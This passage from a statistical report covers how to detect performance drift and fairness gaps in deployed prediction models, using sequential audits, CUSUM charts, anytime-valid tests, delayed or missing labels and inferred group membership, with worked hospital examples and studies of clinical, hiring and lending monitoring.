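The calculation is cautious because it depends only on the smallest group, while a test can also detect gaps between larger groups. Ten of the 12 underpowered characteristics still reached significance in most diseases. The largest gap, 70 points, appeared when Roy and colleagues combined race with insurance. They did not test it, and it is unreliable because the smallest of those 14 groups had about three ill patients. Detecting one more or one fewer of them would change that group's true positive rate by about 33 points.

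Pitsiorlas and colleagues found a similar limit in their sequential audits. They audited models that predict income and set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the difference between men and women. Each audit stopped when the evidence for a violation or for compliance crossed a boundary, and none used more than 4,000 people. They repeated every audit 20 times with the people in a different order. The next table shows the results when the auditor saw only the models' yes-or-no predictions. Each row covers two models.

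| Measure and dataset | True gap | Average number of people checked | Correct verdict | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity, Adult | 17 points | 191–215 | 100% | 0% |
| Statistical parity, California census | 9 points | 2,349–2,412 | 70–75% | 25–30% |
| Equal opportunity, Adult | 7.5–8 points | 2,492–2,751 | 20–30% | 70–80% |
| Equal opportunity, California census | 1–2 points | 1,257–2,711 | 70–90% | 0–30% |

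Much of the difference comes from how far each gap exceeds the tolerance. A 17-point gap exceeds it by 12 points, and a 9-point gap exceeds it by 4. With a third of the distance, the audit needed about 12 times as many people.

A test that always used the full budget gave the correct verdict in at least 95% of runs, but the comparison is partly circular. The Adult data contained 3,362 people with the outcome, and the full-budget test for equal opportunity checked all of them, so it calculated the same gap that defined the correct verdict. A hospital cannot do this, because it wants to know about future patients as well as those in its records.

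The sequential audit's boundaries also have no exact guarantee, because Pitsiorlas and colleagues took them from Wald's test, which was designed for a simpler problem. In two of 20 runs, the audit reported a violation for a model whose true gap was below 1 point. Most of its failures, however, were undecided runs, which are less harmful as long as nobody treats them as a pass.

### When doctors act on the predictions

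These simulations leave out the problem, mentioned earlier, that a flag may lead to treatment that prevents the illness. Suppose doctors treat a random 24 of the 32 patients the model flags in group B each month, and treatment prevents half of the cases that would otherwise occur among them. Without treatment, 16 of the 32 would fall ill. With it, six of the treated patients and four of the eight untreated ones do, for a total of ten.

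The positive predictive value appears to be 31% instead of 50%. The true positive rate appears to be 71% (10 out of 14) instead of 80%, because all four ill patients whom the model did not flag are still counted. If doctors acted on flags more often in one group than in the other, that alone could make the model's measured performance differ between the groups.

Feng and colleagues studied this feedback in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. In their example, a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and a doctor who sees the prediction decides whether to book a follow-up appointment. If doctors mostly book appointments for high-risk patients, the positive predictive value looks too low. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, looks too high, which can delay an alarm.

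A standard remedy gives more weight to patients whose treatment decision was unlikely. In group B, each flagged patient has a one in four chance of going untreated, so each of the eight untreated patients counts four times. They represent 32 patients, 16 of them ill, which gives the correct predictive value of 50%. But the estimate depends on only eight people. It is also wrong if doctors choose whom to treat using information that is missing from the records.

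Feng and colleagues compared six CUSUM procedures, pairing each of three checks with data from routine care and with data from a trial that assigned appointments at random with known probabilities.

| What the chart checks | With routine care | With randomised care |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above set limits | Reweighting, after a preliminary period to learn whom doctors treat | Reweighting with known probabilities |
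| Predictive values stay above set limits in each listed subgroup | The same, but subgroups that nearly always get one treatment can count for less | Reweighting with known probabilities |
| Predicted risks are not overconfident in any subgroup | No reweighting or preliminary period | No reweighting |

A model is overconfident if it predicts an 80% risk of returning to hospital for a group of patients when 70% of them return, or a 10% risk when 20% return.

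The simulations tested the procedures in 12 scenarios. The relationship between patients' data and the outcome changed at the 500th patient, either for everyone, for a subgroup that the charts already tracked, or for a subgroup that only partly matched a tracked one. The charts ran for up to 4,000 patients, with the chance of a false alarm limited to 10%.

The overconfidence check was consistently the most likely to detect the change, and its advantage was larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Whether subgroup predictive values did better than averages depended on how widespread the change was and whether it fell within a known subgroup. Randomisation sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, who were rarer in routine care, and slowed it when the change affected patients without appointments, but it made little difference to the overconfidence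 check.

A seventh chart did not account for treatment. It was the fastest of all when the change affected everyone, but partly because the apparent predictive value had fallen before the change, when doctors began to use the model. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

Feng and colleagues consider the overconfidence check with routine data a reasonable choice for this model. But it may raise an alarm over a very small subgroup, or over a model that was never well calibrated, and its result is harder to explain to staff than a predictive value. The simulation favored the methods that reweight patients, because it assumed negligible error in estimating whom doctors treat. The affected subgroups contained 35% to 40% of patients, so the results provide little evidence about a group the size of B.

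### Anytime-valid tests on dependent data

An anytime-valid test needs no fixed schedule, but it makes assumptions about the data. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured what happens when a real system breaks them. Their monitor tracked the errors of a program that continually corrected forecasts of things like weather, electricity use and road traffic. Each alarm changed how the program adapted. The study did not use subgroup data. Its test assumes that the results are exchangeable, meaning equally likely in any order. If they are, at most 5% of runs should ever raise an alarm.

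All 135 runs on the original forecasting data raised at least one alarm, although the limit implied that only about seven would. On artificial data that met the assumption, the same test raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs, so the test itself worked as intended.

Some of the 135 runs may have contained real changes in weather or traffic, so another control gives stronger evidence. Han and Qu ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, and all 60 runs raised an alarm. The system learned from each result before making its next forecast, and some part of this loop broke the assumption, but the control cannot show which part. E-detectors did no better on the real data, even with a boundary of 100,000.

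During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms kept automatically resetting the program, and its error rose to 12 times that of the same program without the monitor. The hospital could create a similar loop if it retrained its model automatically after every alarm. An outbreak that brings in many similar patients in the same week could also make their results depend on one another.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a test that avoids the problem. Many companies use one language model as a judge to score another model's answers, and the judge's scoring may shift when its supplier updates it. Li set aside 200 answers with human scores and, for every five new answers, had the judge rescore one of the 200, drawn at random. An e-process tracked the difference between the judge's scores and the human ones. Because the draws are random and the set is fixed, the test's assumption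 holds as long as the judge stays the same.

Li compared the e-process with two other tests on streams of 1,200 answers from two datasets, with 60 streams in each condition. One was a z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level with every new result. The other was a Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, whose boundary Li set using 60 stable streams. The e-process and the Page–Hinkley test both had a false-alarm limit of 10%.

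| Test | False alarms in stable streams | Detection of a subtle change in the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% and 67% | 73% and 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| E-process | 3% and 3% | 97% and 83% |

The z-test's detection rates are a poor measure of how well it detects changes, because they include false alarms. In the first dataset it raised an alarm in all 60 streams that contained a change, but 16 of those alarms came before the change. The e-process stayed within its false-alarm limit, though two false alarms in 60 streams are compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 11.5%.

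A hospital could keep a similar fixed set of old patient records and have the model rescore them. An ordinary risk model gives the same record the same score every time, so even one different score would mean that someone had changed the software. The check would not detect changes in the patients.

### Late and missing labels

A monitor that depends on labels cannot respond before they arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates this with a mental-health model whose positive predictive value fell from 78% to below 70%. With immediate labels, a simple detector raised an alarm soon after the fall began. With a one-week delay, it raised one several steps later. With a delay of a month or a year, it never raised one, but this was almost inevitable because the simulation covered only about a month. More worryingly, checks on the model's inputs, which need no labels, did not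 reliably detect the fall.

If group B's labels arrived three months late, the CUSUM with a boundary of 2.1 would detect a rise in the missed-case rate to 30% after five and a half months instead of two and a half. By then the model would have missed about 11 additional patients.

Until true outcomes are known, confidence-based performance estimation uses the model's own probabilities as provisional labels. If the probabilities of B's 32 flagged patients add up to 16 and those of the 68 unflagged patients add up to 4, the estimated true positive rate is 16/20, or 80%. If a new form of the illness then doubles the number of ill patients among the unflagged without changing their scores, the real rate falls to 16/24, or 67%, but the estimate stays at 80%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that this method typically overestimates performance when the relation between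 inputs and outcomes changes, because it relies on calibration that no longer holds.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, used probabilities in a similar way, but replaced each one with the true label once that label arrived. This recovered the true positive rate in some real datasets, but only partly corrected the positive predictive value and the false positive rate.

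Some labels never arrive, and the model may influence which ones. A bank does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If doctors thoroughly test only the patients the model flags, they may never diagnose some of the others. If they overlooked two of the four ill patients in B whom the model misses each month, the true positive rate would appear to be 16/18, or 89%, instead of 80%. A change in testing habits could therefore look like a change in the model's performance.

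A related problem affects very small groups. A group with two true cases a month has none in about 63% of weeks, so its true positive rate for those weeks is zero divided by zero. Some software records this as 0% or 100%, which puts an artificial jump in the chart. Prati and de Faria instead report no value. They also keep a separate memory for each class, so that a rare outcome does not drop out of a short window. In their experiments, a detector built this way on true and false positive rates raised no excess false alarms when only the base rate changed, whereas detectors that followed the overall error rate did.

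Estimates made without labels still need a breakdown by group. In a simulation reported in *FMMO* (2026), a shift in the age and race data barely changed overall accuracy, but the false positive rate rose by about 33% in the protected group, compared with 26% in the other group.

### Inferred group membership

Group membership may be missing too. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that data protection law may prevent an organisation from collecting it. Auditors in the United States often infer race from a person's surname and neighbourhood. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) describes two ways to use the resulting probabilities. Auditors can assign each person to a group, or they can use the probabilities as weights, so that a person with a 70% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.7 of a member.

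Random errors in this assignment shrink the measured gap, as errors in recorded membership do. Suppose the model catches 80% of ill patients in A and 65% in B. The hospital assigns 24 ill patients to B, of whom 17 really belong there, and 86 to A, of whom 83 do. The measured rates are 79.5% and 69.4%, so a gap of 15 points looks like one of 10. In general, if the errors are unrelated to the model's performance within each group,

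measured gap = true gap × (correct share of those assigned to A + correct share of those assigned to B − 1)

Here the factor is about two thirds. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) similarly shows that the error grows in proportion to the true disparity. The method is therefore least accurate for the large gaps that are most important for an alarm to catch.

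Errors that follow a pattern can instead make a gap look larger. For example, half of B's ill patients might live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to B, and the model might catch 50% of them but 80% of B's other ill patients. B's true rate is then 65%. If the hospital recognises only the patients in those neighbourhoods as members of B, it measures a rate of 50% and a gap of 30 points instead of 15. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) traces this bias to differences within a group between people whose membership is easy to infer and those whose membership is hard to infer. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), studies of group averages have often overestimated disparities for similar reasons. The paper also shows that using inferred race can shrink the measured differences between groups in audits that use regression.

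More data does not remove either bias. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) offers one way to handle this by combining two estimates that, under certain conditions, lie on either side of the true gap. The method works for true and false positive rates as well as for the share flagged. The hospital could raise an alarm when the lower estimate exceeds its tolerance, and treat the gap as unresolved when only the upper one does.

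If the assignment errors stay constant, the hospital can also compare each inferred group with its own past. A change will still appear only two thirds of its true size, so the hospital would need about 2.2 times as many cases to detect it.

### Calibrating a boundary on stable data

Despite their different data and methods, these experiments all showed that a monitor's false-alarm rate depends heavily on how well its baseline and assumptions fit the data it receives, and that gaps close to the tolerance can stay unresolved after thousands of cases. A hospital can reduce the first problem by setting the boundary on its own data from a period when the model worked acceptably, but it can do little about the second except wait.

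The baseline from such a period is an estimate, and a standard calculation of the run length ignores its error. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated a CUSUM chart that should have averaged 100 observations between false alarms. When they estimated the baseline from past data, the real average varied widely from one chart to the next, and the variation was still noticeable with 1,000 past observations.

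Correcting the boundary so that the run length is right on average over all possible baselines produces even more charts with frequent false alarms, because a few charts with very long run lengths raise that average. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone promising a run length specify whether it is such an average or applies to the baseline actually in use.

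Gandy and Kvaløy instead choose a boundary that reaches the target run length with, say, 90% probability. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the baseline from the stable data, and find the boundary that would give the target run length if the estimate were exact.
2. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the stable data, with replacement, and estimate the baseline again.
3. For a chart that uses the new baseline, compare the boundary that seems right from the new dataset with the boundary it would really need on the original data.
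4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and raise the boundary from step 1 by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of the repetitions.

The hospital can use a shortcut for group B because the chart depends only on the missed-case rate. It calculates an upper limit that the true rate has only a 10% chance of exceeding, then sets the boundary so that false alarms are a year apart on average even if the true rate is at that limit. The table assumes the model missed 20% of B's ill patients in the stable data.

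| Stable data from B | Upper limit for the missed-case rate | Boundary | Average time to detect a rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, 60 true cases | 27% | 4.4 | 6.4 months |
| 1 year, 240 true cases | 23% | 2.9 | 3.8 months |
| 3 years, 720 true cases | 22% | 2.5 | 3.1 months |
| Rate known exactly | 20% | 2.1 | 2.5 months |

Protecting against a misjudged baseline adds a little over a month of delay with a year of data, and almost four months with three months of data. A new hospital might do better to start with a lower boundary, respond to alarms with a quick file review, and recalculate the boundary as stable data accumulate.

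The shortcut works for yes-or-no results. For other measures, such as average scores, the hospital may not know how the results vary when nothing is wrong. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) sets the boundary by resampling the stable data. The boundary also varies with the time since the score was last zero.

Resampling one case at a time scrambles the order of the cases. If similar patients tend to arrive together, the real score can climb further by chance than scores computed from the shuffled cases, and the boundary will be too low. The hospital can keep some of the order by resampling whole weeks instead. If that raises the boundary sharply, the cases depend on one another, and the hospital has less evidence than the same number of independent cases would provide.

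Han and Qu recommend running the complete system, as deployed, on data known to contain no change. For the hospital, the test would include the delay in labels, any inferred group membership and any automatic retraining. The data should come from a stable period that played no part in setting the boundary. With only 20 true cases a month in B, a few months without an alarm prove little, so it is better to repeat the test on many resampled years.

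The hospital can then add a fault of known size. If it relabels as missed one in eight of the cases the model caught in B, the missed-case rate there rises from 20% to 30%. Repeating this with different starting dates shows how long the alarm takes to go off in the hospital's own data.

Roy and colleagues advise fixing the target false-alarm rate before calibration and recalibrating when the patient population changes. But the hospital should not recalibrate automatically after every alarm, because a real deterioration would then become part of the new baseline. Someone should first find out why the results changed and whether the new level is acceptable for group B.

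## What monitoring of clinical models has shown

Researchers have tested the monitoring of clinical models in live use and in replays, where they run the monitor over past records as if the cases were arriving one by one. In a replay, they often know the outcomes already, so they can see how performance changed in each subgroup and try several alarm thresholds on the same data. But nobody responds to a replayed alarm, so a replay cannot show whether staff would have found the cause or helped patients. Live use shows how staff respond and what practical problems they meet, but it rarely shows how many failures the monitor missed, because the true outcomes are often unknown or arrive late.

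### Ten years of surgical risk models

In a retrospective study of fairness drift in US veterans' hospitals, Davis and colleagues measured the performance of three models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, for women and men and for Black and White patients. The models predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery.

Some gaps already existed in the 2013 test data, where the true positive rate was 14 points lower for women than for men in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model. Both gaps exceed a tolerance of 10 points, although the interval for pneumonia ranged from 1 to 34 points because few women developed it. Women's false positive rates were also 9 to 11 points lower. Complications were less common among women, and AUROC did not clearly differ between the sexes, so differing base rates may explain much of these gaps.

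The only automatic alarm in the study used the ADWIN detector to track calibration for all patients together. Over the ten years, it led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. The effect of recalibration on subgroups was hard to predict. In all three original models, the gap in accuracy between women and men widened over time. Recalibration returned the gap to about its original size in the readmission model and reduced the increase in the mortality model, but made no difference in the pneumonia model.

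The calibration gap between women and men shrank because the original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women. A monitor that only compared the two groups would have shown an improvement.

Davis and colleagues set no boundary for the subgroup gaps themselves. They looked for trends over the whole decade, so their analysis shows that fairness drifted, but not when an alarm would have sounded or how many false alarms would have preceded it.

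Even a national dataset would have provided few cases for a quarterly alarm. About 3,700 women had an operation each quarter, and fewer than 40 of them died within 30 days. With 40 deaths, a true positive rate of 80% has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Native American patients had about 290 operations a quarter, with perhaps seven cases of pneumonia. The analysis by race included only Black and White patients because the numbers for other groups were too small.

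### A predictive value that fell with the base rate

In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) reran a model that the veterans' health service uses to score more than five million veterans on their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The main analysis counted the top 10% of scores as high risk. The positive predictive value fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Kolla and colleagues estimate that the higher false positive rate added about 18,300 false positives.

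An alarm on this measure would have sounded even though the model found almost the same share of the patients at risk. Because the cut-off always flags a tenth of veterans,

PPV = *p* × TPR / 0.10

The base rate *p* fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the true positive rate stayed close to 48%. The lower base rate alone would have reduced the predictive value to 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower base rate, including fewer hospital admissions during the pandemic.

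They also found that the predicted probabilities had become less accurate for the patients at highest risk, while the AUROC stayed stable. The base rate does not explain this fault so simply. For this model, a calibration alarm restricted to high-risk patients would have been more useful than one on predictive value. The main results for veterans are not broken down by subgroup.

### FAMOS

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for commercial tools that read chest X-rays. The monitor is federated, meaning that patient data stay at each hospital and only summary results go to a central dashboard. They ran two tools on 898 past X-rays from one British hospital trust and 564 from another. FAMOS tracked the images, the tools' findings and how often human readers agreed with them.

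Luis and colleagues monitored the tool's findings with risk-adjusted CUSUM charts. For each finding, a regression on baseline cases estimated how likely the tool was to report it, given the patient's age and sex. The charts then added up evidence that the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved. If the tool normally reports a finding in 10% of similar patients, doubling the odds raises that to 18% and halving them lowers it to 5%. To set each alarm limit, they simulated 5,000 runs in which nothing changed and chose the value that about 5% of the runs crossed.

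The charts raised alarms about four findings at the first trust. One tool had begun to report a type of lung opacity more often than expected and two features of the aorta less often. The other reported masses in the middle of the chest more often.

Nobody knows whether these alarms were real. The study had no confirmed diagnoses and no change with a known date, so it does not report how many alarms were false or how long detection took. Chance could explain some or all of the alarms, because Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts. For example, monitoring 40 findings in both directions would take 80 charts, and if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would produce four false alarms on average.

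FAMOS had no separate charts for subgroups. Adjusting for age and sex helps prevent alarms caused by a change in the patient mix, but it does not reveal when a tool has changed only for women.

The charts also track a tool's output, whether or not it is correct. At the hospital in the example, if the true positive rate in group B fell from 80% to 70%, the share of B's patients flagged would fall only from 32% to 30%. The odds of a flag would fall by only 9%, far less than the halving that the chart is designed to detect. The chart would probably not raise an alarm, even though the model would miss two more of B's patients every month.

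The image monitor marked 78 of the 898 X-rays as unusual. Most had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient, so the list was useful for quality control. But the method was flawed as an alarm for change because Luis and colleagues calculated the limit from the same images. They set it just above the level that the most unusual tenth exceed, so it would mark a little under a tenth of almost any set of images. A hospital could avoid this by fixing the limit during a stable period and checking whether the share of later images above it rises.

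Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the tools' results in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the tools stayed level at the first trust and rose from about 70% to 83% at the second. The readers there may have learned when to rely on the tool, or may have stopped checking it carefully. A regression across all four readers detected the rise, but no individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limit.

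The hospital can measure agreement at once, without waiting for labels, but the estimate is almost as noisy as the true positive rate. If doctors normally accept 70% of the flags in group B, one month's 32 flags give a standard error of about 8 points.

The study's platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second trust's data too late, so the results for images and findings come from the first trust alone. A hospital whose labels arrive three months late needs to keep its data for much longer than 30 days so that staff can investigate when an alarm sounds.

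### Monitors in live use

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology tools that it built itself. In *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues at the French company Therapixel analysed scores from the company's tool at four US centres. Kelly and colleagues' study of Google's mammography system had a live phase at 12 British screening sites.

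| | Mayo Clinic | Therapixel | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Runs, failures, staff responses, image settings, patient demographics | Distribution of scores from 1 to 10 | Share of women recalled |
| Boundary | Limits based on earlier counts or development data | Correlation with a reference below 0.95 | More than 2 points above the first human reader |
| Who responds | IT staff and the AI team, with a yearly review | Users and the company, as a proposal only | The research team |
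| What alarms led to | Repairs, one tool retired, better training material | No action reported | A new cut-off at both services |
| Performance by subgroup | Not reported | Not tracked | Too few cases to judge |

At the Mayo Clinic, most of the problems were technical. Weekly runs fell to zero for two tools. In one case, someone had changed the description of a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those images to the tool. In the other, a change to the computer systems had disconnected the tool, and the clinic retired it because another model could do the same job. Before the clinic expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such failures from radiologists who were waiting for results.

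In another case, a tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed increasingly often during 2024, although its running average failure rate stayed below 5%. The yearly review traced the failures to very large or finely sliced images, many of them from a new type of scanner. The team stopped sending such images to the tool and developed a new model for them. When the tool failed, specialists took a median of 44 minutes to produce an outline, compared with 19 when they started from the tool's version. The problem resembled a subgroup failure because, if one group of patients had mostly been imaged on the new scanners, its results would have arrived later, with little effect on the average.

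Cook and colleagues use patient demographics to detect changes in the patient population and help find the causes of failures, but they do not report how well the tools work for each subgroup. The clinic may already have some of the data to measure this, because it keeps the outlines that staff have corrected by hand for three tools. These could serve as labels for each subgroup without a long wait.

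Therapixel's method compares the distribution of scores at each centre with a reference distribution from tests before deployment. Aguilar and colleagues applied it to about 36,600 results from 2021 and 2022. Over the whole period, the correlation with the correct reference was at least 0.975 at every centre. When they deliberately used the wrong reference, for example from another manufacturer's machines, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.83. They then set the alarm threshold at 0.95. The rule can therefore detect a gross error, such as software set up for the wrong machine. But one centre's correlation was 0.923 in one month, which is below the threshold, and they still concluded that the tool had behaved as expected.

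The measure is also poorly suited to detecting missed cancers. Suppose that the shares of women with scores from 1 to 10 are normally 30, 22, 15, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2.5, 1.5 and 1%. If the tool instead gave a 1 to every woman who would normally score 8 or more, the correlation would still be 0.995. Aguilar and colleagues recognise that correlation does not show how serious a shift is. They add a measure of how far the scores have moved, but set no boundary for it.

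A fixed correlation threshold doesn't adjust for small samples either. The smallest centre had 784 results in nine months, so a subgroup with a tenth of its patients would have about nine results a month. With so few women spread over ten possible scores, the correlation would fall below 0.95 by chance in most months.

In the live phase of the Google study, the system's results did not affect anyone's care, so clinicians' actions could not distort the measurements. After about two weeks, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other service, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference was about one point. After Kelly and colleagues chose a less sensitive cut-off for each service, the difference fell to 2.0 points at the first service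 but was still 5.3 points at the second, well outside the boundary.

They write that changes in machine type doubled the recall rate, but their figures from past records, given earlier, show an increase of about 70%. The live rise also had other possible causes, since the data behind the original cut-off were about eight years old, and the human readers' habits and the mix of cases had since changed. The recall rate alone cannot separate these causes.

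A new cut-off can correct the overall recall rate and still widen a gap between subgroups. If the newer machines caused most of the rise, a stricter cut-off for everyone would make the system miss more cancers among women screened on older machines. In the past records, the system recalled Asian women and women in their fifties somewhat too readily, mainly at cut-offs outside the range chosen for the study. Rechecking the subgroups whenever the cut-off is changed would be wise.

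The live phase was too short for such a check, with only 73 cancers detected at screening. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing their five-point margin takes 150 to 200 such cancers in each subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the live phase's rate of 7.9 cancers per 1,000 women, that many cancers would require 19,000 to 25,000 examinations. A group that made up a tenth of the women at these two services would need three to four years to reach that number. Pooling results from many services would shorten the wait, and Kelly and colleagues recommend central oversight and windows of several lengths.

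### How many hospitals monitor their models

The best figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a national survey of US hospitals. It found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models in their electronic records systems in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals checked their models.

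| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Another 18% did not know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* and *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* both give 58.1% as the share of hospitals that monitored models after launch. In the breakdown by Chang and colleagues, this is the lower figure, which counts only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models.

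The survey does not show how many hospitals monitor by subgroup. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the survey has separate questions on accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch. A hospital that tested a model for bias once, before launch, and has since tracked only its overall accuracy could answer yes to all three. At least 53% of the hospitals must have both checked for bias and monitored after launch, since 79% and 74% add up to 153%, but not necessarily for the same model or at the same time. If every hospital that monitors subgroups also reported checking for bias, the share that monitors by subgroup could be anywhere from zero to 74%.

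Published reports suggest that subgroup monitoring of clinical models is uncommon. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed reports on models in real use published between 2010 and 2025. Few described ongoing monitoring, and only a handful examined performance by race, sex or socioeconomic status. Those that did found changes in calibration and unequal false positive rates. Hospitals may monitor their models without publishing the results, but most of the reports came from large academic hospitals, which probably have more resources for such work than other hospitals.

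Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive models and less likely to check them locally for accuracy and bias. These hospitals also usually have the smallest subgroups, so they would take the longest to detect a performance gap.

About two thirds of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Even a modest failure rate could therefore affect many patients.

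### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI-based medical devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that the agency has described its work on how these devices perform in real use and has asked for views on how organisations evaluate them after deployment. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, but Schabacker gave no timetable. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI, and has received the first reports.

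Health Data Management's account of the FDA's work and ECRI's contract gives no numerical limit. In 2025, Kolla and colleagues proposed that regulators could set standards for acceptable drift. In the studies above, the researchers themselves set the limits of two points, 0.95 and 5%.

A single official boundary would be hard to apply, because the same gap could easily be chance in one hospital's small subgroup but strong evidence of a disparity in a national programme. A regulator could more sensibly set the tolerance and require each hospital to calculate its boundary from its own numbers.

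Regulators can also decide in advance how a manufacturer may respond to an alarm. Kelly and colleagues point to predetermined change control plans, in which the regulator approves certain changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them. Such a plan could allow a new cut-off after an alarm if the manufacturer reports subgroup results before and after the change.

For now, much of the responsibility lies with hospitals. Runquist (2026) warns in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are developing the oversight needed to detect inequity, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements.

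Schabacker advised hospitals to settle, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene. The need to intervene can arise suddenly, as it did when a sepsis model described by Davis and colleagues raised 43% more flags early in the coronavirus pandemic and staff temporarily switched it off. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 74% of hospitals made several people or committees accountable for evaluating predictive models. Sharing accountability brings in more expertise but can leave nobody clearly in charge when an alarm sounds. The hospital in the example should therefore name one person who can suspend the model for group B and one who can approve its return, with deputies for both.

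## Alarms in lending, hiring, advertising, welfare and policing

Outside medicine, organisations mostly monitor a model's selection rate, the share of a group that gets the job, the loan or the advertisement, because they often cannot tell how often the model is right. An employer, for example, rarely learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. Comparing selection rates tests for statistical parity, so a gap may come from different base rates between groups rather than a fault in the model.

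### Hiring and the four-fifths rule

US federal agencies adopted the best-known disparity trigger in 1978, in guidelines on employee selection. The rule divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral procedure puts a group at a disadvantage.

The ratio alone doesn't account for chance. Suppose 20 men and 10 women apply to a firm, which hires 10 of the men and 3 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.6, well below the limit of 0.8. But if the firm had picked 13 applicants at random, it would have hired three women or fewer about 26% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. Hiring one more woman would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8. Even if the firm hired half of all men and half of all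 women in the long run, the ratio for women would fall below 0.8 in about 27% of hiring rounds of this size.

A large employer can get the opposite result. If it hires 1,000 of 2,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes. Yet the eight-point gap is about four standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. At the men's rate, the employer would have hired 80 more women.

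Under the guidelines, a gap beyond four fifths may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give cases of this kind low priority, but it did not change the employment statute.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. Employers must publish the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a low ratio does not by itself violate it. The auditor may exclude from the ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the category's size and selection rate.

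A limit based on a group's share of the data is a poor guide to whether the group is too small to test. Under a 2% limit, an auditor could leave out the ratio for a category of 150 people among 10,000 applicants, even if the tool selected 35% of them and 50% of everyone else, a gap of more than three standard errors. The auditor would still have to calculate the ratio for a category of five people among 200 applicants, although a single decision could change it by a large amount. A minimum count, with an interval beside each ratio, would make more sense.

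### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

Upstart is a US company whose model assesses applicants for consumer loans. From 2020 to 2024, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored it under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. The monitor's trigger required a disparity to be both statistically significant, so that chance was an unlikely explanation, and practically significant, so that it was large enough to matter. Of the two employers above, the small firm's disparity would not meet the first requirement, while the large one's would meet it but might not meet the second.

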